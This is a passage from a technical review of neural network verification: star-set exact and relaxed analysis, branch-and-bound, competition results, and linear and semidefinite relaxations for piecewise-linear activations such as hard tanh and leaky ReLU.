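By the same argument, the smallest and largest values of zⱼ over Z are valid bounds lⱼ and uⱼ for the real network, because Z contains all its pre-activations. Verifiers usually compute such bounds by treating each hidden layer as the output of a shorter network and bounding that network first, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*.

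Bounds observed in testing are not enough for soundness, because an untested input can exceed them. Suppose a developer runs a network on thousands of images, sees a ReLU neuron's pre-activation x stay between −1 and 1, and builds the triangle for that interval. Its chord is y = (x + 1)/2. If an untested image produces x = 2, the chord gives 1.5, but ReLU returns 2. The triangle also allows no x above 1, so the verifier would rule out that image and wrongly conclude that the neuron's output never exceeds 1.

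The mistake then spreads to the next layer. If that layer computes ReLU(1.5 − r), the verifier calculates that 1.5 − r is at least 0.5 and replaces this ReLU with the identity. For the untested image, 1.5 − r is −0.5, so the ReLU returns 0 rather than −0.5.

Bounds that are too wide keep the relaxation sound but make it looser. For example, the triangle for [−2, 3] also contains the ReLU graph over [−1, 2], but its area is 3 instead of 1.

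### The star-set method

Antal and colleagues store these sets as star sets. A star set has a centre c, direction vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. To turn an input set given by linear inequalities into a star, we take c = 0, use the unit vectors as directions, and impose the inequalities on the coefficients.

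The relaxed method then processes each layer as follows:

1. It replaces c with Wc + b and each vᵢ with Wvᵢ. The constraints on the coefficients stay the same.
2. For each neuron, it writes the pre-activation as a linear function of the coefficients. Two linear programs find the smallest and largest value, l and u.
3. If a ReLU neuron is stable, it leaves the coordinate unchanged (l ≥ 0) or sets it to zero (u ≤ 0).
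4. If the neuron is unstable, it adds a new coefficient for the neuron's output, together with the three triangle constraints. The new coefficient takes the place of the old coordinate.

For hard tanh, hard sigmoid or the unit step, the constraints of the corresponding hull replace those of the triangle.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, whose first layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The input star has centre (0, 0) and unit directions, so α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂. The affine step changes the directions to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, and the method adds two coefficients:

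α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ α₁ + α₂, α₃ ≤ (α₁ + α₂ + 2)/2

α₄ ≥ 0, α₄ ≥ α₁ − α₂, α₄ ≤ (α₁ − α₂ + 2)/2

The layer's outputs are α₃ and α₄. Adding the two upper constraints gives α₃ + α₄ ≤ α₁ + 2, so their sum is at most 3. Interval arithmetic would give 4, because it bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. The star accounts for them by keeping α₁ and α₂ in the constraints.

But the true maximum is 2. The star reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where it allows both outputs to be 1.5 although both ReLUs return 1. The combination is loose even though each triangle is the tightest possible for its neuron.

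This looseness also affects later layers. Suppose the second layer computes ReLU(α₃ + α₄ − 2.5). In the real network, the pre-activation never exceeds −0.5, so the output is always 0. The relaxed method bounds the pre-activation between −2.5 and 0.5, so it treats the neuron as unstable, adds a fifth coefficient and allows outputs up to 0.5.

### Splitting instead of relaxing

The exact method of Antal and colleagues uses the same stars but no triangles. At an unstable ReLU, it splits the star into a part where the pre-activation is negative and a part where it is nonnegative. It sets the coordinate to zero in the first part and leaves it unchanged in the second. For an activation function with n pieces, it splits the star into up to n parts, discarding any that are empty. Since the function is affine on each part, the union of the final stars is exactly the set of outputs the network can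 produce.

In the example, cutting at x₁ + x₂ = 0 and at x₁ − x₂ = 0 gives four stars. The sum of the two outputs is 2x₁ on one star and x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0 on the other three, so it never exceeds 2.

Exact analysis can also produce counterexamples. It never adds coefficients, so the original ones still describe the network's input. If an output star overlaps the forbidden region, the coefficients of the points in the overlap give all the inputs that cause the violation. The relaxed method can't do this, because a point in the overlap may exist only in the relaxation and never be an output of the network.

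The number of stars can double at every unstable ReLU. Branch-and-bound avoids some of this growth by splitting only when a relaxed bound is too weak. Suppose we want to prove that the sum in the example never exceeds 2.5. The first relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, which is too weak, so we split at x₁ + x₂ = 0. On the negative side, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 2, so that half needs no further splitting. On the other side, the relaxation still gives 3, so we split again at x₁ − x₂ = 0, and both of the resulting parts have a maximum of 2. This proves the property with three parts instead of four.

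Splitting is sound because every input falls into at least one part. For piecewise-linear functions it can also be complete, since splitting at every breakpoint leaves only linear pieces, which need no relaxation.

GenBaB, a method by Shi and colleagues, extends branch-and-bound to almost any nonlinear function. It keeps a pool of subproblems, each with its own pre-activation bounds. It removes a subproblem from the pool, picks a neuron and a point p between that neuron's bounds l and u, computes new relaxations of the function on [l, p] and [p, u], and bounds the output again. It discards the parts it has proved and returns the others to the pool. It picks the neuron by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound.

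For ReLU the only sensible choice of p is 0. For other functions, GenBaB chooses p to minimise the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides,

∫ₗᵖ (U₁(x) − L₁(x)) dx + ∫ₚᵘ (U₂(x) − L₂(x)) dx,

where U₁ and L₁ are the lines on the left part and U₂ and L₂ those on the right. It solves this problem in advance for many pairs of bounds and stores the answers in a lookup table.

Hard tanh shows why the choice matters. On [−2, 3] its hull has area 3. Splitting at the midpoint, 0.5, leaves two triangles with a total area of 1.25. Splitting at the breakpoint −1 leaves a straight segment and a triangle of area 2, while splitting at the other breakpoint, 1, leaves a segment and a triangle of area 1. (GenBaB uses one line on each side instead of the hull, so its areas can be larger.)

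Splitting and relaxing again can bring large gains for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine activations, Shi and colleagues raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. This is evidence for the method in general, but sine has no linear pieces, so we can't infer how much a function such as hard tanh would gain.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Antal and colleagues implemented both star-set methods in HyPro, an open-source C++ library, and tested them on four groups of networks. Each run used a computer with 16 cores and 16 GB of memory and had a time limit of 48 hours. The exact method used eight threads, and the relaxed method used one.

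The largest group is ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on horizontal manoeuvres to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The table combines the average times with the per-network outcomes that Antal and colleagues list in the appendix of their 2023 workshop version.

| Property | Networks | Exact method: outcome | Exact method: average time | Relaxed method: proved | Relaxed method: average time |
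|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 proved | 35,245 s | 0 | 2,293 s |
| 2 | 36 | 2 proved, 31 violated, 3 timeouts | 44,716 s | 0 | 2,316 s |
| 3 | 42 | 42 proved | 279 s | 29 | 12 s |
| 4 | 42 | 42 proved | 98 s | 32 | 11 s |

The relaxed method was between 9 and 23 times faster. The difference in computing work may be up to eight times larger, because the exact method ran on eight threads. The exact method's average time for property 2 also leaves out the three networks on which it ran out of time.

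But the relaxed method's speed is of little use when it returns "unknown". On property 1, it took 38 minutes per network and proved nothing, while the exact method took almost ten hours and proved every case. Property 2 is a less fair test because it is false for at least 31 of the 36 networks, so no sound method could have proved it for them. On properties 3 and 4, the relaxed method proved 61 of 84 true cases in seconds.

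The number of stars helps explain the pattern. On property 1, the exact method ended with between 39,835 and 1,296,311 stars, and the largest case took 37 hours. On properties 3 and 4, it usually needed fewer than 5,000. The relaxed method failed in 15 of the 19 cases where the exact method needed more than 5,000, and in 8 of the other 65. Many stars mean that many neurons actually switch between their pieces, and each of those neurons also adds a triangle to the relaxation.

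The appendix covers six more properties, each on a single network. The relaxed method proved none of them. The exact method proved three, reported one violation and ran out of time on the other two.

All these times compare two methods within one program. Antal and colleagues could not run NNV, the leading star-set tool, because they had no licence for MATLAB, which it needs.

Antal and colleagues also used ACAS Xu to test their exact method for arbitrary piecewise-linear functions. They entered each ReLU as a general two-piece function and compared the results with those of the ReLU-specific code. On all 90 instances (45 networks with properties 3 and 4), the two versions gave the same verdicts and the same numbers of stars and variables, though the general version was noticeably slower on some. This is a good check of the ReLU case, but Antal and colleagues go too far in saying it demonstrates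 that the general analysis is correct. ReLU is continuous and has only two pieces, so the test didn't cover functions with jumps or more than two pieces.

### Removing a bound

In another experiment, Antal and colleagues removed property 4's upper limit on the speed of the network's own aircraft. They tested 13 networks with a time limit of 30 minutes. The exact method proved the unbounded property for seven networks and found it false for six. The relaxed method proved it for none and ran out of time on four. With the speed limit in place, the relaxed method had proved seven of the 12 true cases.

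A ReLU whose input has no lower or upper bound has no upper line. Once one input is unbounded, the relaxed star stays unbounded from layer to layer, and more and more neurons look unstable. On one network, the number of coefficients rose from 82 to 238, and every neuron from the fourth layer on added a coefficient. Exact splitting is less affected because only one of the two parts remains unbounded after each split.

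Antal and colleagues conclude that exact analysis is more efficient for unbounded inputs, but the stronger argument for it here is that it proved something. It was faster in elapsed time on 12 of the 13 networks, although it again had eight threads to the other method's one. Multiplying its times by eight gives the most processor time it can have used, and by that measure it is still clearly ahead on six networks.

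### Drones, a thermostat and a sonar classifier

Antal and colleagues tested two robustness properties on each of the eight drone networks, which keep a hovering drone at a chosen altitude. The networks have 12 inputs and two or three hidden layers. The exact method proved nine of the 16 cases, found violations in three and timed out on four. The relaxed method proved none. It usually took less than three seconds, and in one case it stopped without a proof after 0.8 seconds on a property that the exact method proved in 45 minutes.

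The thermostat network takes the temperature and whether the heater is on as inputs, and has two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons and a unit step at the end. It should switch the heater off between 22 and 23 degrees. The exact method showed that it doesn't always do so, while the relaxed method was inconclusive. When Antal and colleagues ran the network on an input from the violating set, it left the heater on.

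Both methods proved the unbounded property that the heater comes on at any temperature below 17 degrees. The exact method took 77 milliseconds and the relaxed method took 111. So the relaxed method can handle an unbounded input, at least when the network is tiny.

The sonar network uses the strength of echoes at 60 angles to tell rocks from metal cylinders. It has 60 ReLU neurons, followed by a hard sigmoid and a unit step. Across 208 data points, the exact method proved robustness to changes of at most δ in each input for 126 points at δ = 0.01, 175 at 0.001, and 202 at both 0.0001 and 0.00001. The six points left unproved at the two smallest values of δ probably include some that the network already mislabels.

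The 2025 article compares the two methods on four sample points at all four values of δ. The exact method proved 14 of the 16 cases and the relaxed method 13. At δ = 0.01, the exact method took 4 to 206 seconds per point, and the relaxed method took less than half a second.

These figures favor the relaxed method, but the full tables in the workshop version contradict each other. At δ = 0.01, the relaxed method reports at least nine points as robust (including the second and sixth) for which the exact method reports a violation, so one of the two programs must have been wrong.

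The evidence points to the relaxed one. For the eleventh point, it proves robustness at δ = 0.001 but returns "False" at δ = 0.01, which is a different verdict from "inconclusive". The set for δ = 0.01 contains the set for δ = 0.001, whose points all get the right label, so a sound over-approximation would have to include that label. The workshop version's faulty hard sigmoid formulas are a plausible cause, though the tables aren't enough to confirm it. The 2025 article corrects most of these formulas but prints the same running times for its four sample points, to the millisecond, so its results seem to come from the old runs. The relaxed sonar results are therefore poor evidence for the method. The ACAS Xu and drone results don't have this problem, because those networks contain only ReLUs.

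### The yearly competition

The VNN-COMP competition tests more tools on much larger networks. A tool's score depends on how many instances it settles within the time limit, with no points for speed. Most benchmarks use ReLU, but four in the 2026 round described by Ladner and colleagues included other piecewise-linear functions. The table also includes ACAS Xu for comparison.

| Benchmark | Nonlinear functions | Parameters | Instances | Average time limit |
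|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace | leaky ReLU, max pooling, squaring | 1.8 million | 6 | 1 hour |
| VGGNet16 | ReLU, max pooling | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |
| CCTSDB | ReLU, max pooling, clip | 100,000 | 39 | 6 minutes |
| Traffic signs | sign, max pooling | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 8 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | ReLU | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes |

Clip is hard tanh with adjustable limits. The competition allows about two minutes for an ACAS Xu instance, while the exact method in the HyPro experiments averaged almost ten hours on property 1.

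The tool α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, won VNN-COMP in 2026. It also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The star-set tool NNV came fifth of seven tools in 2025 and fifth of 13 in 2026. NNV combines the approaches described above by first running the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample, then trying a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and using exact analysis only if these fail.

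Another star-set tool, nnenum, came sixth in 2025 and eleventh in 2026. Its rank is weak evidence about star sets, because it entered only 12 of the 30 benchmarks in 2026 and a tool scores nothing on benchmarks it skips. The overall ranking adds up scores from all benchmarks, so a high rank doesn't show that a tool handles leaky ReLU or sign activations well.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in 2026, gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. It searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property with relaxed bounds, without splitting. It computes these bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, and it came ninth. Besides splitting, the winner had a graphics processor, extra constraints that tighten the relaxation, and years of tuning, so splitting accounts for only part of the difference.

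## Do line-based, zonotope and semidefinite relaxations extend in the same way?

The competition winner α,β-CROWN builds on α-CROWN, which bounds each neuron with one upper and one lower line instead of the full convex hull. This lets α-CROWN compute bounds without a linear-programming solver. Zonotope verifiers are more restricted because their two lines must be parallel. Semidefinite relaxations add a quadratic equation for each neuron, but not every piecewise-linear function satisfies such an equation.

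### One slope and one shift

By the breakpoint test, the tightest sound lines with slope m for a piecewise-linear function f are

y ≤ mx + maxₜ (f(t) − mt) and y ≥ mx + minₜ (f(t) − mt),

where t runs over l, u and the breakpoints between them (including the limits on both sides of any jump).

For an unstable ReLU, t takes the values l, 0 and u, where f(t) − mt equals −ml, 0 and (1 − m)u. The smallest of the three gives the lower line:

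| Slope | Lower line | Where it touches the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ m ≤ 1 | y ≥ mx | (0, 0) |
| m > 1 | y ≥ mx + (1 − m)u | (u, u) |
| m < 0 | y ≥ m(x − l) | (l, 0) |

With l = −1, u = 2 and m = 1.5, the unshifted line y ≥ 1.5x would require an output of at least 3 at x = 2, where ReLU returns 2. The rule lowers it to y ≥ 1.5x − 1. This line is sound but useless, since y ≥ x is a tighter bound for all x < 2. The useful slopes run from 0 to 1 for ReLU, from γ to 1 for leaky ReLU, and from −1 to 1 for the absolute value, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) also states.

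Hard tanh works the same way, except that its upper and lower lines pass through different breakpoints. On [−2, 3], useful lower lines pass through (−1, −1) with slopes from 0 to 1/2, and useful upper lines pass through (1, 1) with slopes from 0 to 2/3. The limits of each range are the slopes of the two hull edges that meet at that point.

### Parallel lines: zonotopes

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) defines a zonotope as the image of a cube under an affine map. We can write it as a centre plus a sum of direction vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. A zonotope is therefore a star set whose only constraints are the separate ranges of its coefficients. The largest value of any coordinate is the centre's value in that coordinate plus the sum of the absolute values of the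 direction vectors' entries there, so we can compute bounds quickly, without a linear program.

The price is the shape of the relaxation. To pass a neuron through its activation function, a verifier picks a slope m, computes the upper intercept B and the lower intercept b from the rule above, and sets

y = mx + (B + b)/2 + ε(B − b)/2,

where ε is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. The range of ε can't depend on x, so the vertical gap is B − b everywhere and the two lines are parallel.

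For a convex function, the narrowest band has the same slope as the chord. For ReLU with l = −1 and u = 2, this band is 2x/3 ≤ y ≤ 2x/3 + 2/3. Its area is 2, while the triangle's is 1. The band for ReLU, leaky ReLU or absolute value always has twice the area of the triangle, because its height equals the triangle's greatest height.

For functions that are neither convex nor concave, the chord's slope may be a poor choice. On [−2, 3], the chord of hard tanh has slope 0.4 and gives a band of area 6, while slope 0.5 gives 0.5x − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, with area 5. A verifier can find the best slope by trying the slope of each hull edge. The band's width changes linearly with the slope m as long as the lines touch the same two corners, so its minimum occurs at a slope where one line switches corners and therefore lies along an edge.

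For the unit step, a sloping band is no improvement on the rectangle around the graph. The band must include both 0 and 1 at the jump, so its height is at least 1, the same as the rectangle's.

The earlier network with outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, shows the effect on bounds. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so the best slope is 1/2 and the sum of the outputs becomes

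x₁ + 1 + ε₁/2 + ε₂/2.

This ranges from −1 to 3, whereas the star set gave 0 to 3. The lower bound is looser here because the zonotope allows negative ReLU outputs, which ReLU never produces.

### Two free lines: DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly and CROWN also keep two lines per neuron but choose their slopes separately. Kern and colleagues note that most such methods minimise the area between the lines. A line's average height over an interval is its height at the midpoint, so the area is smallest when the upper line is as low as possible at the midpoint and the lower line is as high as possible there. For ReLU, the upper line is the chord, and the lower bound is y ≥ x if u > −l or y ≥ 0 if u < −l.

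| Function and interval | Area of hull | Best two free lines | Best parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU on [−1, 2] | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Absolute value on [−1, 2] | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard tanh on [−2, 3] | 3 | 4.58 | 5 |
| Unit step on [−2, 3] | 2.5 | 4.17 | 5 |

To bound the network's output, these verifiers use back-substitution, which works from the output to the input:

1. Start with the linear expression to be bounded, such as the difference between two scores.
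2. Replace each pre-activation with its formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs.
3. Replace each activation with one of its two lines.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, then take the largest value over the input box.

In step 3, the sign of an activation's coefficient determines which line the verifier uses. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative, because an expression with a negative coefficient is largest when the activation is smallest.

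Suppose we want an upper bound on ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) in the network above. The true maximum is 2, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The first ReLU gets its chord, (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, and the second gets a lower line, m(x₁ − x₂), with m between 0 and 1. The expression is then at most

(0.5 − m)x₁ + (0.5 + m)x₂ + 1.

Any m up to 0.5 gives the exact maximum of 2, while m = 1 gives 3. If we used the chord for the second ReLU too, the expression would reduce to x₂, and we would wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 1.

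Soundness follows by induction. Kern and colleagues show that each substitution gives an expression at least as large as the one before, so the final expression bounds the original from above. The proof requires only that the activation function's two lines are sound on [l, u], so it covers every piecewise-linear function that has such lines, with or without jumps.

The verifier also runs this procedure twice for every earlier neuron to get its pre-activation bounds, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Under mild conditions, the result equals the one a linear-programming solver would find with the same two lines per neuron. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* propagates bounds forwards from the input, but it uses the same sign rule, splitting each weight matrix into its positive and negative parts.

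### Optimising the slopes

The best slope depends on the property as well as the neuron. In the example above, m = 0 was as good as any. But for a lower bound on ReLU(z) − z with z between −2 and 2, m = 0 gives −2 and m = 1 gives the exact answer, 0. A rule based only on the area between the lines can't distinguish these cases.

α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks. This carries no risk to soundness (apart from rounding errors), because every slope comes with a valid intercept. The search can start from a poor guess, follow an inaccurate gradient or stop early, and the bound it has reached is still true. A ReLU slope between 0 and 1 doesn't even need a shift.

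For other activation functions, tools have relied on formulas that experts derive by hand, or on sampling followed by a soundness check. Kern and colleagues point out that such a check is too slow for gradient descent, which would have to repeat it for every new slope. Their method, SLiR, recomputes the intercept from the slope at each step. If the activation function is piecewise linear, this takes at most two evaluations per piece.

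For some curved functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives all the points where f has slope m. The maximum of f(x) − mx over [l, u] must be at one of these points or at l or u. For other curved functions, SLiR encloses f between two piecewise-linear functions, called envelopes, and applies the rule to those.

SLiR builds the upper envelope in two stages. First it approximates f by chords, lengthening each chord until the error reaches about 0.0001. This stage uses ordinary numerical routines and gives no guarantees. Then it shifts each chord up until the chord is certain to lie above f. To find a safe shift, it needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that f never changes by more than L times the change in x.

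A Lipschitz constant gives a guaranteed bound on a function from a few samples. If a function g has Lipschitz constant 1, g(0) = 0 and g(2) = 1, then g can't fall below −x or x − 1 between the two samples. These lines cross at x = 0.5, so g is at least −0.5 on the whole interval. The Piyavskii algorithm evaluates g at the crossing point, which splits the interval in two, and then continues with whichever part has the lowest bound. It can stop at any time with a valid lower bound.

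SLiR improves on this by letting the user supply smaller Lipschitz constants for parts of the interval and by handling the linear term of g(x) = f(x) − sx exactly, where s is the chord's slope. The standard method uses the constant L + |s| for g, so with L = 1 and s = 0.5 its two lines have slopes −1.5 and 1.5. SLiR bounds f first and then subtracts sx, which gives slopes −1.5 and 0.5. Kern and colleagues prove that the new lines are never looser, and that one is strictly tighter whenever s isn't 0.

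The experiments compared SLiR with four other tools on image classifiers that use six smooth activation functions. The table shows the number of images verified out of 100. The "possible" columns give the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound tool could verify more.

| Activation | Handwritten digits: possible | Best other tool | SLiR | Small photographs: possible | Best other tool | SLiR |
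|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 88 | 16 | 25 | 59 | 14 | 16 |
| GELU | 92 | 73 | 75 | 60 | 20 | 21 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 11 | 86 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| LogLog | 85 | 24 | 32 | 39 | 27 | 28 |
| Mish | 92 | 28 | 66 | 60 | 19 | 20 |
| Swish | 86 | 76 | 76 | 61 | 24 | 23 |

The paper's headline figure of 7.8 times as many verified properties comes from LiSHT on the digits, where SLiR verified 86 images and the next best tool verified 11. On the photographs, SLiR verified at most two more images than the next best tool, and on Swish it verified one fewer. After optimisation, SLiR performed about as well as α-CROWN's hand-made lines for the sigmoid and tanh, but it took longer. Both verified 33 images for the sigmoid, and SLiR verified 21 against α-CROWN's 20 for tanh.

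SLiR's results also depend on how it searches for slopes. It uses a sigmoid to map an unrestricted parameter to a slope within the hull's limits. When Kern and colleagues optimised the slopes directly instead, the number of verified digits fell from 32 to 24 for LogLog and from 25 to 22 for AtanSq.

None of the tested activations is piecewise linear, so we can't infer from these results how much slope optimisation would gain for hard tanh or leaky ReLU. But the construction is easier for piecewise-linear functions, because each function serves as its own envelope. SLiR needs 154 lines of code for a set of functions that takes 1,340 in α-CROWN, and this saving in programming effort should carry over too.

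### Lines for the derivative

Some properties concern a network's derivative as well as its output. A control barrier function assigns a number to each state of a physical system, such as a robot. It certifies safety if that number is negative in all unsafe states and the system can always keep it from falling below zero. Checking the second condition requires bounds on the network's gradient, which is a product of weight matrices and derivatives of the activation functions.

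For leaky ReLU, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* uses these bounds:

| Bounds | Function | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | y = x | 1 |
| u ≤ 0 | y = γx | γ |
| l < 0 < u | γx ≤ y ≤ chord | between γ and 1 |

The derivative of leaky ReLU is a step from γ to 1, so the slope-and-shift rule also applies and can improve the last entry. The line γ + (1 − γ)x/u is also a sound lower bound. With γ = 0.1, l = −1 and u = 2, using it instead of the constant γ reduces the area between the bounds from 2.7 to about 2.03.

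The paper's software supports leaky ReLU, but its experiments use only tanh. Its definition of a control barrier function requires a continuous derivative, which a leaky ReLU network doesn't have. The derivative bounds are correct, but they don't complete a safety proof for such a network.

The paper's printed rule for tanh is unsound on some intervals that contain zero because it uses the tangent at l as the lower bound. For l = −0.5 and u = 3, this line has slope 0.786 and reaches 2.29 at x = 3, although tanh never exceeds 1. The slope-and-shift rule would keep the slope and shift the line down, giving y ≥ 0.786x − 1.364. If the software uses the printed formula, the experiments need to be repeated.

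### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxations start from an exact description of ReLU, which *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) writes as

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0.

*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) explains that the equation makes y equal to 0 or x, and that the inequalities make y the larger of the two. Unlike the triangle relaxation, this description contains no pre-activation bounds.

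The equation y² = xy isn't convex. To relax it, a verifier collects the number 1 and all the network's values in a vector v and forms the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries. The equation then becomes a linear equation between two entries of P, and the only nonconvex requirement left is that P has the form vvᵀ. The relaxation requires only that P is positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors. The real network's values satisfy this weaker condition, so the relaxation is sound.

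In effect, the relaxation turns every number into a vector. Let e be the vector that replaces 1. It has length 1, and the value of any other quantity is the dot product of its vector with e. The equation y·y = y·x puts the tip of y on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the tip of x. The furthest this sphere reaches in the direction of e is half the value of x plus half the length of its vector. If X is the entry of P that stands for x², this means

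y ≤ (x + √X)/2.

The bounds on x limit X to at most (l + u)x − lu. For l = −1 and u = 2, the relaxation therefore allows y up to √2/2, or about 0.71, at x = 0. The triangle, the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron, allows y only up to about 0.67 there.

The advantage appears when several neurons share inputs. In the earlier example, the true maximum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 2. Applying the bound above to both neurons limits the sum to x₁ plus half the combined length of the vectors x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1, the squared lengths of their sum and difference total at most 4, so the lengths themselves total at most 2√2. The output is therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, whereas the triangles allowed 3. Because 2.41 is below 2.5, the semidefinite relaxation proves the limit of 2.5 without the splitting that branch-and-bound needed.

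Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced a semidefinite relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to this relaxation. However, *SDP-CROWN* (2025), which tries to bring similar tightness to bound propagation, reports that the running time of existing semidefinite solvers grows roughly with the cube of the problem size, making them too slow for even medium-sized networks.

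*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks* uses the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with an adjustable weight called a multiplier. As with the slopes in α-CROWN, any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and optimising them only makes it tighter.

### Two pieces fit one equation, three don't

Fazlyab and colleagues describe any function of the form max(αx, βx) in the same way as ReLU. For leaky ReLU this gives

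y ≥ γx, y ≥ x, (y − γx)(y − x) = 0,

and γ = −1 gives the absolute value. If leaky ReLU has a slope γ above 1 for negative inputs, the two inequalities reverse and the equation stays the same.

*(DNN)^2* (2026) builds a relaxation on the two nonnegative quantities y and y − x, whose product is zero for ReLU. The paper covers only ReLU networks and calls this restriction significant, but the algebra also works for leaky ReLU with γ < 1. In that case, p = y − γx and q = y − x are nonnegative with product zero, and we can recover x = (p − q)/(1 − γ) and y = x + q.

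No single quadratic equation describes the graph of hard tanh. If a quadratic equation holds at three points of a line, it holds on the entire line. An equation satisfied by the whole graph would therefore hold on the lines y = −1, y = x and y = 1, but the solutions of a quadratic equation can include at most two lines, unless every coefficient is zero. The equation (y + 1)(y − x)(y − 1) = 0 holds on all three lines, but it is cubic, so the matrix of pairwise products can't represent it.

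For functions other than ReLU, Fazlyab and colleagues fall back on sector inequalities, which keep the graph between two lines through a chosen point. Hard tanh always lies between 0 and x, for example, so y(y − x) ≤ 0. One sector is loose, but they suggest combining sectors at several points, and they illustrate this with three sectors for tanh. For hard tanh, two sectors at the breakpoints are enough for an exact description:

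−1 ≤ y ≤ 1, (y − 1)(y − x) ≤ 0, (y + 1)(y − x) ≤ 0.

The quadratic constraints for hard tanh put its output y between its input x and 1, and also between x and −1. If x lies between −1 and 1, only y = x satisfies both. If x > 1, the first constraint requires y ≥ 1, which together with the bound y ≤ 1 gives y = 1. Similarly, y = −1 if x < −1. A verifier could also write hard tanh with two ReLUs and give each ReLU its own equation.

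Even the unit step can be described by quadratic constraints, namely y² = y, xy ≥ 0 and x(y − 1) ≥ 0. At x = 0 these allow both y = 0 and y = 1, as any closed description must. Semidefinite relaxation therefore extends beyond two pieces, but the constraints have to be derived separately for each function, whereas the slope-and-shift rule requires only a list of end points.

### A leaky region to help the solver

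In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) trace a different problem with deep networks to the geometry of the relaxation. Standard semidefinite solvers require the permitted region to have an interior point, meaning a permitted matrix P with only positive eigenvalues. For small classifiers of handwritten digits, the smallest eigenvalue of the best such matrix averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers, it was zero to within numerical error.

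One cause is a neuron with an upper bound of zero. Its bound constraint forces the matrix entry for y² to be zero, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal can't have only positive eigenvalues. The verifier removes such neurons when it finds them. Ueda and colleagues also list inactive neurons that the verifier fails to detect as a cause, but their proof covers only neurons whose stated upper bound is zero.

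They tried five remedies. One of them, LeakySDP, replaces the ReLU constraints with

y ≥ 0.01x, y ≥ x, y(y − x) ≤ 0.

For positive x, these still force y = x. For negative x, they allow every y from 0.01x to 0, the region between a leaky ReLU and the horizontal axis. The allowed region still contains the ReLU graph, so the change is sound. The paper's text places the extra region at positive inputs, but its constraints place it at negative ones.

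The test used ten images and five networks of each depth, with 20 neurons per layer. The table gives the share of problems solved by LeakySDP, two of the other remedies (ε-SDP and B-Remove) and two older methods (SDP-IP and LayerSDP). ε-SDP allows an error of up to 0.01 in the ReLU equation, and B-Remove drops the bounds on all hidden neurons.

| Layers | SDP-IP | LayerSDP | LeakySDP | ε-SDP | B-Remove |
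|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

"Solved" here means the solver reduced the gap between its upper and lower estimates of the optimum to below 10⁻⁶. It doesn't mean the network was robust, or that the relaxation was tight enough to prove it. A failure doesn't always rule out a proof either, since a valid lower bound can be enough to prove robustness before the solver reaches the optimum.

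LeakySDP did no better than SDP-IP at any depth, and worse at six, eight and ten layers. Ueda and colleagues explain that it enlarges the feasible region only at negative inputs, so it can't help much when most neurons are active. The bound constraints may be another reason. The paper defines them as bounds on the activation's output, so the lower bound for an unstable ReLU is 0 and the constraint becomes y² ≤ uy. This already forces y ≥ 0, which excludes the region LeakySDP was meant to add.

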